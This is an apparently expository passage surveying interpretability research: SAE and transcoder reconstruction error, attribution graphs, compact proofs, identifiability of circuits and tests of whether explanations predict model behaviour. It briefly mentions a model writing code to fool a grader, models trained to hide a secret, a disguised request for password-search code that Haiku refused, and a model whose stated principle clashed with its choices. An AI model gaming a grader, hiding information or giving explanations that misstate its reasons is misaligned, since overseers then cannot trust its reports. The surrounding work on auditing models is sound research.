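Much of the research on remainders concerns explanations built from *features* instead of whole attention heads or neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the usual remedy, a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If the auxiliary network tries to reproduce the same activation it took in, it is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). With $h$ for the activation, it computes

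$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the function $f$ keeps most of them at zero. The dictionary often has at least 32 times as many features as $h$ has numbers. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is strongest. One feature in Google's Gemma 2, for example, seems to respond to the ends of plural subjects, such as "The keys".

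Training rewards the SAE for reproducing $h$ and also restricts how many features it may use at once. These aims conflict, so $\hat{h}$ never quite equals $h$. The difference is the *reconstruction error*, which researchers often report as a fraction of the activation's squared size:

$$\text{nMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2}$$

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be scaled so that a perfect SAE scores 0 and one that always outputs zeros scores 1. On this scale, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measured 0.162 for an SAE with 32,768 features on Qwen-2.5-7B. They also trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. It scored 0.097 on that average but 1.799 on individual tokens, which is much worse than outputting zeros. Whether the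 part it leaves out is small therefore depends on whether it is supposed to explain turns or tokens.

A lower error on tokens doesn't guarantee that the features show what a researcher wants to know. One answer in Der and colleagues' data gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (it is 88). The turn-level features included one for wrong answers to puzzles like this. The leading token-level features included ones for digits and numerical reasoning, but none that marked the answer as wrong. Der and colleagues picked their examples by hand to show the contrast, so this one illustrates it but doesn't show how often it happens.

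A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's *output* from the MLP's input. It can therefore replace a piece of the network's computation, which an SAE can't do.

### The replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to rebuild a language model out of interpretable parts. In their version, the *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They replaced all the MLPs with the transcoder's features and kept the original attention heads, producing a *replacement model*. They built one for a small research model with 18 layers, using up to 10 million features, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using up to 30 million.

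The best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most probable next token on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were harder than ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues left out those where the original gave its top token a probability of 80% or more. As with MIB, they also left out every prompt the original got wrong, so the score doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

The average reconstruction error in this replacement was only about 11.5% (21.7% for Haiku). An error of that size can still change the next token half the time because errors compound. Each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong activations from the layers before it, and the transcoder wasn't trained on such activations.

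### Why error nodes make the match exact

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model, which has no such gap. They run the original model on the prompt and record, at every layer $\ell$ and every token position, the difference between the true MLP output $y^\ell$ and the transcoder's version $\hat{y}^\ell$. They then add this difference back as a constant:

$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell, \qquad \hat{y}^\ell + e^\ell = y^\ell$$

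They also freeze, at their values from the original run, the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier tokens) and the factors that rescale activations between layers. All the activations and logits now match the original exactly.

The match would be exact even if the transcoder were useless. If someone deleted all 10 million features, $\hat{y}^\ell$ would be zero everywhere and $e^\ell$ would equal the whole MLP output. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything. The error terms are still useful, because they show where the unexplained part enters and how large it is. Ameisen and colleagues draw the computation as an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and the errors. Arrows lead out of the error nodes but never into them, so a reader can see that an error node raised the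 probability of a token, but not what the error node depended on.

The constants are also correct only for one undisturbed run. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions). The exact values matched less well, with a normalised error of about 0.4, and the gap grew over further layers.

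Some omissions don't show up as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that mark tokens after "(B)" as following the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to, and the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, the OpenMOSS group has since added interpretable attention components to the method, and the site can draw these fuller graphs for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

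### Scoring completeness

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Both use the absolute size of each arrow, scaled so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's direct inputs that come from tokens and features instead of errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

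The replacement score is stricter than completeness. Suppose that 80% of the input to every node comes from tokens or features. Completeness is then 80% however long the chains are. But only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the influence traces back to the prompt in a chain of two steps, and only 41% in a chain of four. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each, had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. This is probably largely because their graphs tend to have longer chains.

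The scores use the absolute values of the arrows, so a helpful error and a harmful one can't cancel out, as they can in an average logit difference. But the scores describe only the local replacement model with its frozen attention, so the graph for the war question could score well even though it leaves out the interesting step.

### How much of the error is predictable

Researchers can test whether an SAE's error matters more to the rest of the network than noise would by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and comparing the damage with that from a random change of the same size. Gurnee (2024) found that the reconstruction did more damage, and called SAE errors "pathological". Follow-up work, reviewed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), found that the effect disappears if the comparison uses changes that point from one real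 activation towards another. A plausible reading is that most random directions have little effect on a network, whereas SAE errors lie in directions it uses. If so, the errors are no worse than other realistic disturbances, but they aren't harmless.

Engels and colleagues then measured how much of the error can be predicted from the activation alone. They took about 247,000 activations from text run through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted linear formulas to 150,000 of them and tested the formulas on the rest. The formulas explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error. The error itself, including its direction, was harder to predict. The formulas explained between 15% and 72% of it, depending on the SAE, and typically about half.

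Some of this success is unsurprising because the error is part of the activation, so even patternless noise in the activation would be partly recoverable from it. The way the error changes as the dictionary grows is more informative. The linearly predictable portion shrinks, as it should if it contains features that a small dictionary cannot include. In the middle layers, the other portion, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stays about the same size when the number of active features is held fixed. If that trend continues, larger SAEs alone will never remove it.

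Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear portions of the error separately. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features for an SAE to learn. The nonlinear error still affects behaviour, since each portion accounted for a share of the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. This kind of dictionary seems unable to describe the nonlinear error, but that is a limit of the method and doesn't show that the error is noise.

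Attempts to reduce the reconstruction error have had mixed results. A better procedure for choosing which features to activate cut the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear portion almost unchanged. Features from earlier parts of the network predicted up to about 10% of the total error. Der and colleagues mention work from 2026 that does without learned features and traces circuits directly through the model's own neurons. This leaves nothing to reconstruct, but researchers then have to make sense of the neurons.

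### Proofs that have to cover the remainder

An average score lets a researcher set a small remainder aside. *Compact proofs*, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, don't allow that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the method. Researchers turn an explanation $E$ into a program $V$, which takes the network's weights $\theta$ and returns a number that the network's accuracy provably cannot fall below:

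$$V(\theta, E) \le \text{accuracy of the network with weights } \theta$$

Such a proof is good if its bound is *tight*, meaning close to the true accuracy, and if the proof is *compact*, meaning that a computer can check it with little work. For the addition model, the simplest proof runs the network on all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives a perfectly tight bound and requires no understanding of the network, but it is as long as the list of inputs. With 20-digit numbers there would be about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs, too many to check.

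An explanation shortens the proof by covering many inputs at once. If the circuit really handles each column separately, a proof can check the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, with and without an incoming carry. That makes 200 cases per column and 600 for three columns, instead of 810,000. But the proof must also show that the rest of the network can't overturn the circuit's answer. Suppose that on input $x$ the circuit alone puts the right answer ahead by $m(x)$ logits, and that everything outside the circuit can reduce this lead by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

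$$\text{accuracy} \ge P\big(m(x) > \varepsilon\big)$$

Unexplained noise can make the guaranteed accuracy much lower than the actual accuracy. Suppose there are 100 leftover parts, each of which moves the lead up or down by 0.1 logits. If their effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1 logit, so they would almost never overturn a circuit's lead of 5 logits. But unless we prove how the parts combine, the bound must cover the case where all 100 push the same way, which makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 10. The guaranteed accuracy is then zero, even though the network is almost always right.

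Researchers can improve the bound in two ways. The first is to check how the leftover parts combine on particular inputs, which makes the proof longer and closer to brute force. The second is to find structure in the leftover parts, for example that 50 of them always cancel the other 50, and state it once for all inputs. Only the second improves the bound while adding little to the proof's length, and it requires understanding the leftover parts. Gross and colleagues likewise found in practice that more faithful mechanistic explanations gave tighter bounds and more efficient proofs.

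The method is harder to apply to large networks, which store many concepts in overlapping directions. The concepts interfere slightly with one another, and in the worst case this interference adds up, just as the 100 parts do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models with more of this interference. A bound of zero for such a model would show only that the proof could not rule out complete failure, and the explanation could still be right.

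### Accuracy against simplicity

Tightness and compactness are special cases of accuracy and simplicity, two of the *explanatory virtues* that Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect from the philosophy of science. By a virtue they mean a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. They define accuracy as the probability of the observed data if the explanation holds. Simplicity is harder to define. It can mean the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these can rank explanations differently. Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being *hard to vary*. An explanation $E$ has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

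$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity. Any addition to the explanation has to improve accuracy by more than it costs in complexity.

Error nodes fail this test. They raise the accuracy to 100%, but they need a new list of numbers for every layer and token position of every prompt. Leaving nodes out also has a drawback, which Ameisen and colleagues measured by deleting the least influential nodes from the graph for one prompt and counting them as error. Completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes left to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. These figures don't identify a correct number of nodes.

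The formula does help distinguish noise from mechanism. In the example of 1,000 sums with 80 errors, the account "the model gets 8% of sums wrong, at random" has a log-accuracy of about −402 bits for the record of which answers were right. Adding a list of the 80 failures raises the log-accuracy to zero, but the list takes about 400 bits to write down, so the account is hardly any better. If the rule "the model drops a carry that has to pass through a nine" takes 100 bits to state and picks out exactly the same 80 sums, an account that uses it gains about 300 bits and also predicts which new sums will fail. On this measure, a remainder counts as noise when its shortest description is about as long as the remainder itself. Researchers can seldom show that no short description exists, although they can show that one does by finding it.

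Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear justification, which makes the explanation easier to vary. Some features also have little effect on the network's output, so they are effectively free parameters. One proposed remedy is to judge an SAE by the total length of its description instead of the number of active features, which penalises needlessly large dictionaries. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi still list the definition of simplicity as an open question.

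### When a remainder may be ignored

A researcher can safely ignore what an explanation leaves out if the explanation doesn't claim to cover it. Der and colleagues' turn-level features discard almost everything specific to individual tokens. This isn't a flaw in an explanation of a reply's tone or topic, but it would invalidate an explanation of why the model chose a particular word.

If the remainder does fall within the claim, the account's defender has to show that it makes no difference. Replacing the left-out activations with values from other prompts should leave the output nearly unchanged on each prompt, not just on average. The remaining misses should also be scattered. If they cluster on one kind of input, such as sums with a nine in the middle, even very few of them are good evidence of a missing mechanism. The test prompts also have to resemble the ones for which people will rely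 on the explanation. Even all this is not enough for a guarantee, which requires a proof that covers the worst case.

The requirement about prompts is hardest to meet when the behaviour is rare. Ameisen and colleagues scored their attribution graphs on 260 prompts. If a model did something unusual on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 260 would have a 77% chance of containing no example of it. Averaging can also hide rare failures that the test does include. If an explanation failed completely on a hundred tokens out of a million, the average error would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points.

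Explanations built from features are also likely to be weakest on rare inputs, because researchers train the dictionary on ordinary text. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asked Haiku for a program to search for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and odd capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. This prompt matters far more than the average one to anyone studying the model's safety.

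Larger dictionaries may not fix this by themselves. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly make their biggest errors on the same tokens as small ones. Researchers could therefore use a small SAE to predict which tokens a larger one will reconstruct badly, and examine those tokens separately instead of averaging them in with the rest. They would still miss any behaviour that depends on a small error, because a slight change in the activations can sometimes change the next word.

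## Why a good fit is not enough, and testing by prediction

An explanation can reproduce all of a network's behaviour and still be wrong, because a different explanation may reproduce it equally well. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if ideal data would leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They chose networks small enough to list the possible explanations instead of searching for a good one.

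### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They then tested each possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR without errors. They found 85 circuits that did.

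Méloux and colleagues also looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading counted as valid if it was consistent with the neuron's activations and with the readings of the neurons that feed into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons that matched each one under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

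One neuron can be interpreted as two different logic gates, as in a circuit whose interpretations Méloux and colleagues list in full. The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. If you treat only the lowest value as "off", the neuron computes NAND, which is true unless both inputs are 1. If you treat only the highest value as "on", it computes NOR, which is true only when both inputs are 0. Arguably the neuron just counts how many inputs are 1, but the search for interpretations allowed only logic gates, so it could not return that answer.

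The totals make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. Two of the listed interpretations differ only in whether a later neuron computes "P or Q" or just "P". In that circuit Q is never true without P, so the two gates always give the same result. Other differences are real, such as those between circuits that use different neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which they found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the effect faded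 after about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model. Méloux and colleagues' most realistic test used a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour of its last few layers, which had three neurons each. They grant that large models might not have so many circuits that fit the same behaviour, but say that someone would then have to show why.

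Having several explanations isn't always bad. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. But two proposed circuits that use different neurons predict different results if someone removes one of those neurons, so an engineer who wants to modify the network has to know which is right.

### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

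Interchange interventions can also mislead, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. When researchers look for a variable along a direction in the activations, they replace only the activation along that direction. This can activate what Méloux and colleagues call a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the network's normal computation.

A small invented network shows how. It answers "yes" or "no" depending on a number $r$, which is either 1 or −1. Researchers are examining a location that holds two other numbers, $d$ and $p$. The first is always equal to $r$, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is always 0, although later parts would use it if it ever changed. The network answers "yes" when

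$$r + 2p > 0$$

The researchers suspect that this location stores the decision. They test the diagonal direction by replacing the sum $d + p$ with its value from a source input and leaving the difference $d - p$ unchanged. Suppose the base input has $r = -1$, so that $d = -1$ and $p = 0$, and the source input has $r = 1$, so that its sum is 1. After the swap, the sum is 1 and the difference is still −1, so $d = 0$ and $p = 1$. The network now computes −1 + 2 = 1 and answers "yes", as the hypothesis predicts. The swap gives the predicted answer for every other pair of inputs too, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

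The location nevertheless has no role in the network's normal decisions. Setting both numbers to zero changes nothing. Swapping both completely also changes nothing, because $p$ is 0 in the source as well. So in this example, comparing the partial swap with a full one would expose the illusion.

Wu and colleagues, whose method for finding such directions was among the targets, published a reply in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of its arguments is that the explanations the method finds are useful because they still allow people to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what it wants an explanation for. In the invented network, the reply is right about control, since moving along the diagonal sets the answer. But ablating this location would not stop the network from deciding. The argument therefore supports using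 the direction to control the network, but not the claim that the network stores its decision there.

### Mappings that do the computing

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues showed more generally that almost any network matches almost any algorithm if researchers allow sufficiently flexible mappings between them, even when the network's weights are random.

Under the earlier hypothesis, a network adds $x$, $y$ and $z$ by first computing $s = x + y$ at a location $L$. The simplest mapping equates $s$ with one neuron at $L$. A flexible mapping can be any reversible formula that converts the activations at $L$ into a new set of numbers, one of them labelled $s$. A network with random weights can't add, but different inputs usually still produce different activations at $L$. A flexible enough mapping can therefore recover $x$, $y$ and $z$ from the activations, add $x$ and $y$, and label the result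 $s$. When a researcher swaps in a new $s$, the mapping has to convert it back into an activation. As long as some activation at $L$ leads to each answer, the mapping can convert the new $s$ into one from which the later layers happen to produce the required answer. The match is then perfect, even though the mapping does all the addition.

Researchers can rule this out by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones. This assumes that networks store variables in a simple way, so researchers will miss any variable that a network stores differently. The higher MIB scores from non-linear methods in the 2025 competition could therefore reflect variables that linear methods miss, or computation done by the mappings instead of the network.

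### Explanations as statistical estimates

One way to tell whether a good fit reflects a real mechanism is to run the same method on a network that cannot contain that mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar test in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some fit by chance.

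The paper lists similar results for neural networks. For example, sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. Its remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which could have come out differently and needs a stated margin of uncertainty. Researchers first declare which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

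$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the network $N$, such as "what would it output if this activation were 5?". The network's true answer is $q(N)$, the explanation's implied answer is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The distribution $\mu$ weights the questions. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error. If several are tied, the researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to return.

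Circuit faithfulness fits this formula with questions about ablations, and interchange intervention accuracy fits it with questions about swaps. The choice of questions can determine whether an explanation is identifiable, as a small example in the paper shows. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two parts, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Three circuits reproduce its behaviour perfectly: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. A preference for small circuits rules out the last one, which is the only complete account, and leaves the other two tied because they are interchangeable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory virtues would leave the same tie.

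Asking more questions distinguishes between the accounts that fit equally well. Suppose a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but an account that includes only $B$ implies 0. Setting $B$ to 1 likewise rules out the account that includes only $A$, leaving only the circuit with both parts. Adding questions can never increase the number of perfect explanations, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

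The comparison with random networks is a standard significance test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and get a score $T_{\text{obs}}$. They then apply it to $B$ copies with randomised weights, get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies with } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If a flexible mapping scored 100% on the trained network and on all 20 copies, $p$ would be 21/21, or 1, and the perfect score would not distinguish the trained network from the random ones.

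The paper applies the test to *probes*, simple formulas that researchers fit to a network's activations to see whether some property can be predicted from them. The first probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, they did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only at the middle layers.

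A probe can succeed on random weights because words like "terrible" leave a recognisable trace in the activations even after passing through random layers. So these probes gave no good evidence that BERT had *learned* to work out sentiment, though people often conclude this from them. The result doesn't mean that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The kind of randomisation also matters. In a third experiment, on where places are in the world, the paper randomised the later layers of a small model but kept its trained word representations. These already contained much of the geographical information, but by the final layers the trained model did clearly better than the randomised copies, so its trained later layers do add something.

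The paper argues that these comparisons can take little compute. Nobody has to retrain the network, some of the comparisons take a single run or less, and researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored. That holds for probes, which take little compute to fit. But if a method trains a large dictionary of features or searches for circuits, using 20 random copies means repeating that work 20 times. Asking many more questions about interventions can also require a prohibitive amount of data.

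The advice also has a scientific drawback, because a researcher who follows it will often have to report several possible mechanisms where an ordinary paper would report one. The paper concedes that the test against random weights is easy to pass. All 85 XOR circuits could pass it together. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses.

### Predicting behaviour on changed inputs

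Most of these checks require access to the network's weights, but another kind of test requires only running the model. A good explanation of what a model did should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Counterfactual simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer make these predictions correctly. The idea applies to any kind of explanation, including one in plain English.

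Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply it to behaviour that nobody planted in advance. They did the work at Anthropic and its fellows programme. One of their examples concerns Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had to explain a script containing this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' system renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` without changing the rest of the code, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Parameter names that suggest a range seem to cause the mistake.

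The system that found this is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. *Sample.* Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
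3. *Investigate.* An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

An investigation for the evaluation costs about $1.90. Karvonen and colleagues produced training data more cheaply by making fewer edits and using 10 responses per prompt instead of 30.

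They use the measured results as the answer key, rather than the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test question is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. They dropped the cases in between. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't recur when they repeated the experiment. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. The false claims are not easy to spot, because the investigating agent had thought each one worth testing.

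### Three tools against a reader of the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

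They scored the estimates by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows how the score changed when Opus had a tool, compared with reading the transcript alone:

| Tool | What it returns | Change in AUROC, main setting | Range over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | An answer to any question about a stretch of activations | −0.005 | −0.005 to −0.001 |
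| Natural-language autoencoder | An English description of the activation at each chosen token | −0.012 | −0.012 to −0.006 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The 15 strongest features at each chosen token, with labels | −0.005 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success. Some of them helped develop the first two tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

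Opus made some use of the tools, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In the `randomNum` case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a number "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. In other cases, the output missed what mattered or misled Opus. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

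Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons, in the paper and in an accompanying blog post, why this doesn't settle what the tools are worth:

- The test is a stand-in. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit and see, whereas people want interpretability tools for questions that no such experiment can answer.
- Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model may represent more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, in a way that is easier for tools to pick up.
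- In practice, people often use the tools to find out what a model believed, which is a different question from what caused its behaviour.
- All three tools read activations. The cause might be visible only in the weights, or it might be in the activations and need a better tool.
- Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

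The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret and an investigator had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual concepts in the activations, which are easy to notice because they have nothing to do with the prompt. An ordinary feature of the prompt would not stand out in this way. They still consider the null result discouraging for harder cases, and recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive only.

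Some people defend the tools as a source of hypotheses that others can then test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, without the cause, to two models trained before the cases were published. For every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included.

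### Explanations that models give of themselves

A more encouraging result comes from the explanations that models give for their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a short description of a case, answered a yes-or-no style question about it, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave a company, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer to a similar case.

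The similar cases came from the same datasets and differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Mayne and colleagues used them because artificial edits can produce impossible patients. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. Each predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

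$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of the 30 points available, so the NSG is 30%.

Explanations helped for every model, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The benefit varied a lot by subject, averaging 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women and said it follows a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong.

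Some of the shortfall comes from the model's inconsistency rather than from the explanations, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimate that this inconsistency caps the NSG at 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured.

This doesn't contradict the CHIVE result. CHIVE's baseline reader has the whole transcript, including anything the model wrote about its reasons, while Mayne and colleagues' baseline predictor saw only the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues' predictors were also weaker than Opus 4.8. That may matter because, when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong.

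The two teams disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, the NSG fell by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and by up to 4.3 for GPT-5. They conclude that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

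The two tests gave outsiders different amounts of information. The outsider saw one answer in Mayne and colleagues' test, but trained on many records of the other model's behaviour in CHIVE's. A model could easily start with more information about its own usual behaviour than an outsider has, and lose this advantage once the outsider has seen enough examples. That would fit both results without the model having any access to its own internal states, although neither experiment tests it directly.

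### Why a good predictor may know nothing of the mechanism

The same replacement experiment shows that a useful explanation may have little to do with how the model works. Explanations written by other models still had an NSG of between 28.0% and 33.2%, about nine tenths of what the models' own explanations achieved. The other models had no access to the internals of the model they were explaining. They had its answer and supplied a plausible reason for it, which is often enough to predict a model that usually behaves sensibly.

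Even an accurate explanation of this kind may not identify the mechanism. Gemma might recognise a familiar sort of function from its parameter names and recall what such functions usually return, without working through the code. Or it might work through the code correctly, but the names might then override the result when it writes its answer. Renaming the parameters would remove the mistake in both cases, so the experiment can't show which happened. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not about internal computation.

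Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that behavioural tests cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs. An explanation may also predict well because it describes something that merely accompanies the real cause, and then fail when one occurs without the other. Testing on new kinds of input makes such an explanation less likely to pass. This can't help with the XOR network, because it has only four possible inputs and all 85 circuits get all four right.

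Šekrst and Geld's main target is the natural-language autoencoder. One part writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. According to Šekrst and Geld, a close match shows only that the description contains enough information to *identify* the activation. A library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents, and a description could likewise identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. This may partly explain why the tool so rarely stated a cause in the CHIVE test, since its training doesn't reward doing so.

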